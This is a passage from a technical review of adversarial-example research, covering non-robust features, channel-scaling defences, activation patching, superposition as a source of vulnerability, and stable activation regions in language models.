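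Nakkiran also built a problem in which every useful feature is hard to change. The pictures are entirely black or white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could tolerate changes of 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. It misclassified almost every test picture after changes of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

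Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They claim that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's attacks don't transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images, which they say strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

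Another criticism, from Nakkiran, is that the definition is vacuous, because for any robust feature one can write down a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real pictures. For example, one can add a term that is zero for real pictures and large for attacked ones. The result would count as a useful, non-robust feature, although the part that an attacker can change carries no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows similar constructions but point out that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition, because a network trained on the next-class set would do badly on real pictures if attacks changed only an uninformative part.

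### What different networks have in common

Nakkiran's attack removes whatever would also fool other networks. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) did roughly the opposite in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures, they attacked ten slightly noisy copies through each of 270 networks and averaged the 2,700 resulting changes. This cancels out whatever is peculiar to one network and keeps what the networks share.

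The average often looked like a faint negative of the object in the original picture. People who saw only this average, with its contrast increased, chose the right class from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases. Rescaled to 0.02 per pixel, the averages reduced the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while changes of the same size computed from a single network reduced it only to 63.3%. At least some non-robust features seem to be fragments of ordinary visible features, hidden in noise that differs from network to network, although Ilyas and colleagues had called non-robust features incomprehensible to humans.

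Networks have less in common when they are trained by different methods. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust and non-robust sets of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on them with four methods. One was ordinary supervised training, and the other three used no labels. These were contrastive learning, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing noise from a picture (the method behind diffusion models). For the networks trained without labels, the researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the activations. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on normal pictures. The lowest of the four results was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. Attacks transferred well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods.

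Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, comparable to a meaningless mark that someone has planted in the training pictures of one class. The comparison goes too far. A planted mark does not help with untouched test pictures, and non-robust features do. What the experiment establishes is narrower: supervised training finds predictive patterns of which other training methods make little use. It also depends on defining a "real" feature as one that is useful to all four methods. (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* explains the same vulnerability by overlap between feature directions.)

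Their criticism of the robust set is harder to answer. Under AutoAttack, networks trained on it in the ordinary way had at most about 19% robust accuracy with an L2 budget of 0.5, and about 12% with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which is half the usual one. Robust accuracy fell as low as 0.2% among networks trained by the other methods. The results also vary considerably with the cropping and flipping of pictures during training. Ordinary training on such a set can make a network somewhat more robust, but it is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

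### Scaling channels by their relevance

A defence could try to limit the influence of non-robust features inside the network, even if the pictures contain them. Two methods from 2021 do this channel by channel. A convolutional layer applies many small filters across the picture, and a channel is the map of numbers that one filter produces.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) reports that adversarial pictures activate channels more strongly and more evenly than ordinary pictures do. Adversarial training corrected the strength but not the evenness. The paper's method, CAS, therefore attaches small auxiliary classifiers to the network and uses them to turn down channels that seem unimportant for the class.

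*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines which channels an attack affects. It defines a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the channel, or how fast the logit would rise if every number in the channel rose equally. A channel is positively relevant if this gradient is above zero and negatively relevant otherwise. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, which has 512 channels, each channel's relevance corresponds to the weight the final layer gives it.

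In an ordinary network, attacks reduced the correct class's logit by raising the negatively relevant channels and lowering the positively relevant ones. Adversarial training reversed much of this, but around 150 negatively relevant channels still responded much more strongly to attacked pictures than to unaltered ones. The network's robust accuracy also differed greatly between classes, at 69.0% for cars and 16.7% for cats under twenty steps of PGD. For cars, but not for cats, the most active channels were generally those with the largest weights.

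The CIFS method rescales the channels in the last two blocks of the network during both training and use:

1. A small probe network makes a preliminary prediction from the layer's activation.
2. The method adds the probe's two highest logits and computes the gradient gᵢ of the sum with respect to each channel i.
3. It turns the gradients into multipliers, mᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ), and multiplies each channel by its own.

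With three channels and gradients of 2, 0 and −2, the multipliers are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the negatively relevant channel is reduced almost to zero. The method uses two logits because the correct class often ranks second after an attack. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, it ranked first for 46.6% of attacked pictures and in the top two for 71.7%.

However, adding the two logits doesn't measure how well a channel distinguishes the two classes. A channel that raises "cat" by 3 and lowers "dog" by 3 has a relevance of zero, although it helps the network tell them apart. A channel that raises both by 3 has a relevance of 6 without changing the margin between them. Yan and colleagues rely on later layers to separate the two classes. Their results suggest that this works to some extent, since about 6% of attacked pictures fooled the probe but not the final prediction.

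The gains depend strongly on the test. The table shows accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit on perturbation size. The AutoAttack figures come from a reduced version that runs two attacks on 2,000 images.

| Network | PGD, 20 steps, end of training | Reduced AutoAttack, end of training | PGD, 100 steps, best point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.6% | 44.0% | 49.5% |
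| CAS | 45.3% | 42.7% | 45.7% |
| CIFS | 51.2% | 46.2% | 49.8% |

The improvement from CIFS shrank from 4.6 percentage points under PGD to 2.2 under the reduced AutoAttack. Adversarially trained networks tend to lose robustness late in training as they overfit, and CIFS mostly prevented that loss. At its best point in training, the unmodified ResNet-18 was about as robust as the CIFS version, and a larger Wide ResNet was more robust without CIFS (54.2%) than with it (52.0%). Stopping training early would therefore have achieved much the same result. CIFS also lowered robustness when the researchers combined it with TRADES, another form of adversarial training.

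A network with CAS did worse than an unmodified one once the attacker took CAS's auxiliary classifiers into account. When PGD ignored them, the CAS network appeared to classify 88.5% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 86.7% of unaltered ones. Higher accuracy on attacked pictures is a sign that the attack was failing. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) proposes scaling individual entries instead of whole channels, on the grounds that attacks do not affect a channel uniformly.

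### Copying clean activations into an attacked run

A channel may respond strongly to attacks without causing the error. To test for a cause, one has to change the channel and see what happens to the prediction. This is called causal intervention, and Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual method, activation patching. Applied to an adversarial picture, it works as follows:

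1. Run the network on the original picture and save its activations.
2. Run it on the adversarial picture, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers compute the result, and check whether the original class returns.

A component can be a neuron, a channel or a larger module. Researchers sometimes insert zeros or the component's average activation over many inputs instead of a saved activation.

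Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a vision transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They used two ordinary recordings, without an adversarial attack. While the network processed the sound of rain, they replaced one module's output with the output it had produced for the sound of a vacuum cleaner. Patching the module in the transformer's first block raised the "vacuum cleaner" logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction to that class. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third block also changed the prediction, but patching later ones did not.

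Testing every component separately takes many runs. A faster approximation, attribution patching, needs only two runs and one gradient computation. It estimates the effect on any measure M of the output as

ΔM ≈ (gradient of M with respect to the activation) · (difference between the two activations)

If M is the margin, this quantity is the product w · δ from the first worked example, with the local gradient in place of w. At least for small shifts, it measures how far the shift moves the decision, which a similarity score does not measure.

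Patching also has limits. In a network without skip connections, copying an entire layer always restores the class, so only patches of smaller parts are informative. These can be misleading when several parts act together. In the worked example, the attack moved the activation from (3, 2, 5, 1) to (2.43, 2.57, 5, 1) and the margin from 1 to −0.13. Restoring either the first or the second entry raises the margin to 0.43 and restores the class, so each appears to be the sole cause. If the attack had instead reached (1.8, 3.2, 5, 1), restoring either entry alone would leave the margin at −0.2, and neither would appear to be a cause. A patched activation also mixes two inputs, so it may be unlike anything a real picture produces. Grant and colleagues raised this problem for such edits in general.

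### Suppressing a feature in robot-control models

Some researchers have used interventions of this kind as defences. For example, an attacker can fool CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, by writing a misleading word on an object. As Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) recount in *Detect and Suppress*, one team disabled the parts of CLIP that pass on information about written words, and another suppressed features found with a sparse autoencoder. Both made CLIP more robust to misleading words.

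Horiba and colleagues tried feature suppression in two models that control robots, π0.5 and SmolVLA, which take camera pictures and a written instruction and output movements. The attack is an adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern placed in the camera's view, so the change is not a faint one. The defence has three parts:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from normal runs. Then switch the patch on and off and find the feature whose activity follows it most consistently.
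2. Train a linear classifier to detect the patch from the model's activations.
3. When the detector responds, replace the activation h with h − λ z d, where z is the feature's activity, d is its direction and λ is the strength of the suppression.

Each setting was tested in 500 simulated runs of ten tasks, with the patch appearing 3 or 10 times per run. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

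| Model and defence | No patch | Patch 3 times | Patch 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 54.4% | 46.8% | 26.0% |
| π0.5, with detector | 54.6% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| π0.5, always on | 35.2% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| SmolVLA, none | 41.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| SmolVLA, with detector | 36.6% | 19.6% | 7.6% |
| SmolVLA, always on | 19.0% | 18.4% | 4.8% |

The largest gain was 6.4 percentage points. With 500 runs per setting, chance alone could produce a difference of two or three points, so the other gains are weak evidence. Even when the researchers told the system exactly when the patch was present, success with ten appearances was 29.2% for π0.5 and 7.4% for SmolVLA, so a perfect detector would not have helped much either.

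Suppressing the feature all the time eliminated about a third of π0.5's normal successes and more than half of SmolVLA's. Both models' ordinary performance evidently depends on this feature, or on something that overlaps with its direction. Using the detector avoided this loss in π0.5, but SmolVLA still lost 4.8 points on normal inputs. The researchers also made the patches to fool the undefended models, so an attacker who knows about the detector might do considerably better.

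## Overlapping features as a route for attacks

The feature that Horiba and colleagues suppressed in the robot-control models may have overlapped with features the robots needed. Features often overlap in neural networks, and an attacker may be able to exploit this.

A feature here is a property of the input, such as "has fur", that a network represents as a direction in activation space. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may need more features than that. For example, ResNet-18 must distinguish a thousand ImageNet classes using a final activation of 512 numbers, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. At least some of its class directions must therefore overlap. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions,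 and later steps can still recover each feature approximately.

Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The activation is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of the activation with vⱼ, which gives

readout of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is called interference, and it would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular.

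### A hundred small nudges

Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and an attacker changes the strength of each by 0.1. Each change alone moves the target's readout by only 0.005. If the attacker chooses every sign to raise the readout, the changes together raise it by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. With random signs, they typically move it by √100 × 0.005 = 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to a neuron that adds up many pixels.

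How much the overlap helps an attacker depends on how the change is limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, the attacker can raise the readout by 0.1 through the target feature and by another 0.5 through the others, six times as much as without overlap. If the limit is on the L2 norm instead, the largest possible rise per unit of length is √(1 + 100 × 0.05²), or about 1.12, compared with 1 without overlap, so the overlap adds only 12%. However, the overlap also lets the attacker raise the readout by slightly raising a hundred unrelated features, which need not change what the picture shows, whereas raising the target feature itself may.

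Ordinary inputs seldom cause this much interference because features are usually sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any one input. If five of the 100 features are present at strength 1, the interference is 0.25. A network can remove it by subtracting 0.3 from the readout and applying a ReLU. Training only has to make this work for combinations of features that occur in the training data, but an attacker can choose one that doesn't. The hundred matched nudges add 0.5, more than the 0.3 the network subtracts, so the network registers a feature that isn't there.

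In a 2022 report on small artificial networks, Elhage and colleagues proposed that overlapping features, known as superposition, could explain adversarial examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts their test, in which the networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. The changes to the inputs were a tenth as long as the average input. Elhage and colleagues calculated the most damaging changes directly from the weights, because the ReLUs output zero for most inputs and give an attacker no gradient to follow. They were reluctant to guess how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

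### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause. Their toy network receives the strengths of 100 features as its input x, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of all the squared weights is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing this sum by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the number of features per dimension. A value above 1 means the network is using superposition.

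Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features occur. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so training packs more of them into the same space. They then attacked each network with a single gradient step, again a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability, measured by reconstruction error, increased with the number of features per dimension. It dipped where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, probably because each feature then interferes with only one other, and the ReLU removes that negative interference.

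Making features rarer also changes the inputs used to test the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make the sparser networks look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs are active, so it can't explain why those networks are more vulnerable.

Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse, whether making networks more robust reduces superposition. They trained new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair that they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. This is weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability, because adversarial training could lower superposition as a side effect. Many robust networks were also more robust than expected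 from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others with the same number of features per dimension.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) reproduced the drop in superposition and found that the adversarially trained networks represented fewer features. To find out which ones they dropped, Elimadi built data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while an ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

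Elimadi identifies the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which would connect the two explanations of adversarial examples. But the data make it almost inevitable that a network will not represent the weak features. When features are present 20% of the time, about six strong features are active in a typical input, each with a strength of about 5.4. The input's length is then about 13 and the attack's is about 1.3, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so a network gains almost nothing by representing it. Real non-robust features may be well worth keeping, because they help to predict the class.

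### Measuring superposition in a real network

Nobody can list all the features in a real network, so nobody can count them or calculate their overlaps directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used the error of a sparse autoencoder. They trained autoencoders to reconstruct the activations of ResNet-18 networks using only 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. The networks had been through adversarial training on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For the same number of directions, the more robust networks gave lower errors. A layer with more features is likely to have more of them active at once, and the autoencoder will separate them less reliably, so Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition.

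They write that they can't think of another change in the network that would lower the error. One possible change is that the activations of robust networks vary along fewer directions, so an autoencoder could reconstruct them with a few directions whether or not the features overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the measure has possible confounders that nobody has tested. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not repeat the first of their two toy experiments on ResNet-18.

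A different measure gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also start from a sparse autoencoder but ask how evenly a network uses its directions. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of all the activity over many inputs, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the activity and three others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. On 100 toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the values calculated from the weights.

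Bereska and colleagues applied it to networks trained with PGD on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The direction of the effect depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network:

- With two classes, adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%.
- Among networks with one hidden layer, narrow ones lost features and wide ones gained them.
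- In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the late layers gained up to four times as many. In a version a quarter as wide, the gain in the late layers disappeared.

Gorton and Lewis's result could still be right for ImageNet, which is a hard task for a ResNet-18. But if robustness can improve while the number of features goes up, reducing that number can't be the only way to improve it. The finding is weaker evidence against a more careful version of the hypothesis, in which the arrangement of the overlaps matters, because F measures how evenly a network uses its directions but doesn't measure the angles between them. The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

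### Deriving the best attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown features by studying the last layer of a classifier, where the weights give a direction for every class. Their toy task has k classes. The input contains one or more pieces of evidence for each class, and the true class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the input x to m numbers and computes one logit per class from them:

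h = Wₑx, logit of class c = w_c · h

If m is smaller than k, the class directions w_c must overlap. The researchers knew the rule that determines the true class, so they could recompute that class after each attack and count only the attacks that left it unchanged.

To turn class s into class t, an attacker wants to raise the logit of t relative to that of s. A change δ to the input raises it by

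(w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ = g · δ, where g = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For a given L2 length ε, this is largest when δ points the same way as g, so the best attack is

δ = ε g / ‖g‖

Entry i of g is vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which input i moves the activation, and w_t and w_s are the two class directions. The best attack therefore changes each input in proportion to how much vᵢ overlaps with w_t − w_s, even if that input is evidence for an unrelated class.

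Three classes in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose classes A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2, and each class has one piece of evidence. The network uses these directions both to store the evidence and to read it.

| Evidence for A, B, C | Logits of A, B, C | True class | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1, 0 | 0.80, 1.00, −0.14 | B | B |
| 0.8, 1, 0.2 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.06 | B | A |

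Adding a little evidence for C makes the network answer A, because C's direction overlaps positively with A's and negatively with B's. If C's direction were (1, 1)/√2 instead, the same change would raise the logits of A and B equally and leave the margin between them unchanged. The effect therefore depends on the arrangement of the directions as well as their number.

The best attack from B to A in this example is proportional to (1, −1, √2), so half of its squared length comes from changing the evidence for C. The margin is 0.2 and g has a length of 2, so the predicted class changes at a distance of 0.1. At that point the evidence is about 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B, and the true class is still B. With three dimensions and perpendicular directions, each logit would equal the evidence for its class. The prediction could then change only when the true class did, so no attack would count as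 successful.

Stevinson and colleagues observed this in trained networks. When m equalled k, the networks learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Increasing the number of classes per dimension made the networks steadily easier to fool, as their robust accuracy for attacks of length 0.2 shows:

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
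|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone doesn't explain the decline. A network with eight classes in two dimensions had a robust accuracy of 11.1%, while one with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2%.

The researchers also compared the attacks that PGD found with the formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. Adding a ReLU to the logits left the two larger cases at 0.96 and 0.92. This agreement is limited evidence for the role of overlap, because g is the gradient of the margin between the two classes in a linear network, and an attack that follows gradients should find it whether or not the directions overlap. Shi and colleagues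 similarly note that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

A 2026 independent replication of the toy experiments supports this reading. Letting PGD run to the end raised the cosine similarity to 1.00 in all three cases. Attacks aimed at a chosen class also matched the formula when m equalled k, although they failed because the directions were perpendicular. The replication confirmed that robust accuracy falls as classes crowd together, but its figures differed somewhat. It found 18.7% instead of 11.1% for eight classes in two dimensions and, using a stronger attack, 70.5% instead of 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions.

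### Why an attack on one network fools another

The formula also offers an explanation of why attacks transfer. Suppose a second network has the same arrangement of directions as the first, but rotated by a matrix Q, so that its weights are QWₑ and Qw_c. Its best attack then points along

(QWₑ)ᵀ Q(w_t − w_s) = Wₑᵀ QᵀQ (w_t − w_s) = g

because QᵀQ is the identity for any rotation. The two networks may have no neuron in common, yet the same change fools both. All that matters is that their directions overlap in the same way.

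Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the training data determine these overlaps by training networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. In the first, the evidence for each class occurred independently. In the second, classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, and in the third, they formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together. For six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between two networks' overlaps rose from 0.18 with independent classes to 0.47 with pairs and 0.92 with the ring. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 33% and then 98%.

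The replication found the same trend, though with different figures. Its results pointed to a different account of how the overlaps arise. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that networks make the directions of classes that often occur together perpendicular, so that the classes don't interfere. In the replication, this happened only when the network had enough dimensions, and with too few, paired classes came to share a direction.

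Ilyas and colleagues also attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to similar data, but they argue that the networks share predictive patterns, not overlaps. The two accounts are compatible. In the example with A, B and C, the best attack exploits C, raises the evidence for A and lowers the evidence for B. A network trained on such attacks could therefore learn something true about A, which would fit the experiment in which networks learned real classes from relabelled adversarial pictures.

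### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers and inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the logits. With a bottleneck of only two numbers, the directions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes have to crowd together. Widening the bottleneck to ten numbers gave them room to spread out, and the average overlap, measured as the absolute cosine between two class directions, fell from 0.61 to 0.12.

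Researchers used the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels to calculate how much each successful attack pushed each logit up or down. They compared this with w_c · (w_t − w_s), the pattern expected for each class c if the activation moved straight along the difference between the directions for the original class s and the new class t. They left out those two classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two numbers, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 numbers to 0.34 with 100. A ResNet-50 and a network of a third design showed the same trend.

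When an attack turned a truck into a car, for example, it also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. But some of the correlation in the narrowest network comes from having only two dimensions. In a plane, a random shift constrained only to favour the new class over the old one has an average cosine of 2/π, or about 0.64, with the predicted direction, so a fair baseline for the 0.89 is well above zero.

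The researchers found a similar pattern without a bottleneck when they increased weight decay, a standard training penalty that keeps weights small. The increase made the activations vary along fewer directions. As the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So ordinary training settings can push the class directions close together even in a layer with 384 dimensions.

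These correlations describe the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. The success rates on CIFAR-10 fit the hypothesis much less well. The table shows the results for transformers with a bottleneck, attacked with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

| Numbers in the bottleneck | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, corrupted pictures | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
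| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The corruptions include blur, noise and weather effects. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rises with accuracy on unaltered ones, while accuracy under attack stays low throughout. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability isn't a general result of having too little capacity. But the same figures also suggest that overlapping class directions aren't its main source in these networks. Spreading the directions out raised robust accuracy from 11.5% to only 13.8%, whereas in the toy task it accounted for almost all the difference in robustness. The attack overturned about 80% of the correct classifications in the most crowded network and about 85% in the least crowded one. Attacks evidently work by some other means when the class directions overlap little.

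That other way could still involve superposition in earlier layers whose features nobody has identified. Stevinson and colleagues made a first attempt to look there with sparse autoencoders on CLIP's vision transformer, but they describe the results as exploratory.

### One cause or the main one

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The toy experiments are good evidence that it is sufficient. In a task where one can check the true class, vulnerability appeared when the directions had to overlap and vanished when they didn't have to.

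Superposition is almost certainly not necessary for adversarial examples in general. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s had no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions, yet the fast gradient sign method fooled it almost every time. This counterexample doesn't settle how much superposition contributes in deep networks, which is the subject of Gorton and Lewis's suggestion. They support it partly by listing six facts that superposition could explain, such as the transfer of adversarial examples between models, the noisy look of adversarial changes, and the loss of ordinary accuracy after adversarial training. Other theories explain many of the same facts, so the list gives little reason to prefer this one.

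Distinguishing between the two positions would require reducing the overlap between features throughout a real network, without changing its training data or ordinary accuracy, and then measuring robust accuracy under a strong attack. Robust accuracy should rise a great deal if superposition is the primary cause, but hardly change if it is one of several sufficient causes, because the attacker should switch to another weakness. Widening the bottleneck in the vision transformers was a partial version of this experiment, since it was limited to the last layer and ordinary accuracy changed somewhat. Its result fits the second prediction better. Bereska and colleagues propose a broader version, in which the network's design would limit superposition.

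If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network must represent fewer features or be wider to become robust. Shi and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and concluded that it was still unresolved whether deep networks in general need superposition to be vulnerable, and how often superposition is the reason they are.

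## Language models that absorb most small activation changes

A language model is also a classifier. Given the beginning of a text, it chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, often with about 50,000 entries. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) writes this step in the same form as the last layer of an image classifier, with one logit per token. The rule for the shortest flipping distance (the margin divided by the length of the weight difference) therefore also applies to a language model's final activation.

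Words can't be changed by a small amount such as 8/255, as pixels can, so researchers who want to study small changes in a language model make them inside the model. The model first turns each token into an activation, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, and each layer then adds its output to that list. Researchers pause the computation at some layer, shift the activation, and then run the remaining layers.

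Studies of small activation changes in language models usually measure how far the output moves rather than whether the top token changes. Common measures are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities and the L2 distance between the old and new activations in a late layer. A small output change usually leaves the top token the same, but it can change the prediction if the top two tokens are almost tied.

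### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tested GPT-2 small on 10-token pieces of web text. Near the start of the network, they rotated the last token's activation towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Researchers call this flat stretch an activation plateau. At 40 degrees, the shift is about 0.68 times as long as the activation itself (2 × sin 20°). When they started from an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

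Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus from the theory of superposition, because a network with overlapping features needs some way to remove the interference between them. It could, for example, treat a feature as absent below some threshold. A random shift changes many features slightly, so most of the changes stay below the threshold. They acknowledge that the plateaus may also arise because GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations that no text produces.

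Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built starting points that were closer to real activations by combining directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In their most careful version, they matched how often each direction occurs and the angles between directions. These activations had weaker plateaus than real ones. A plateau therefore seems to require more than a plausible collection of features, or at least more than the autoencoder had captured.

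### From one stable region to another

A random direction leads away from anything the model normally processes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. They took the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, A and B, and replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. At each value they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original position.

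One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output hardly changed at first, jumped in the middle, and then hardly changed again. The researchers concluded that the two activations lie in separate stable regions with a sharp boundary between them. When the last words had similar meanings, such as "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers interpreted this as movement within one region.

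They then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models, and it sharpened as training went on. Models with random weights showed no jump, and their outputs moved almost in proportion to α. The stable regions therefore result from training, not from the network's design alone. They are also much larger than the regions in which a ReLU-type network is exactly linear. Between two prompts, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of a Qwen2 model switched sign, but the output usually jumped only once. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

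*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) uses the same kind of interpolation to trace the jump to the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper with every additional layer between the shift and the measurement. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's activation separately. Freezing the attention outputs at their average over the interpolation made little difference, while freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus. The size of the MLPs' Jacobians peaked at the boundary.

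Many weak steps of this kind can produce a very sharp boundary. Let r be an activation's position between A and B, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer changes it to r² / (r² + (1 − r)²). After three layers, a position of 0.3 becomes 0.001, so the shift nearly vanishes, while positions of 0.45 and 0.55 become 0.17 and 0.83. The same layers therefore erase a shift that stops well short of the boundary and enlarge a small difference near it. This made-up layer has only one dimension, but the measurements in GPT-2 Large follow the same pattern.

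### Autoencoder errors and the choice of random directions

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported an exception to this tolerance. He replaced GPT-2 small's activations with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions of them. This changed the next-token probabilities considerably more than moving the activations the same distance in random directions. If the autoencoder's errors were ordinary noise, the two changes should have had similar effects.

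Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, suspected that Gurnee's random directions were unrepresentative of real activations. Gurnee had drawn them evenly from the whole activation space, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew pairs of random activations with realistic covariance and used the difference within each pair as the direction. On about 2 million tokens, shifts in these directions generally disturbed the output about as much as the autoencoder's errors did. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably at other layers.

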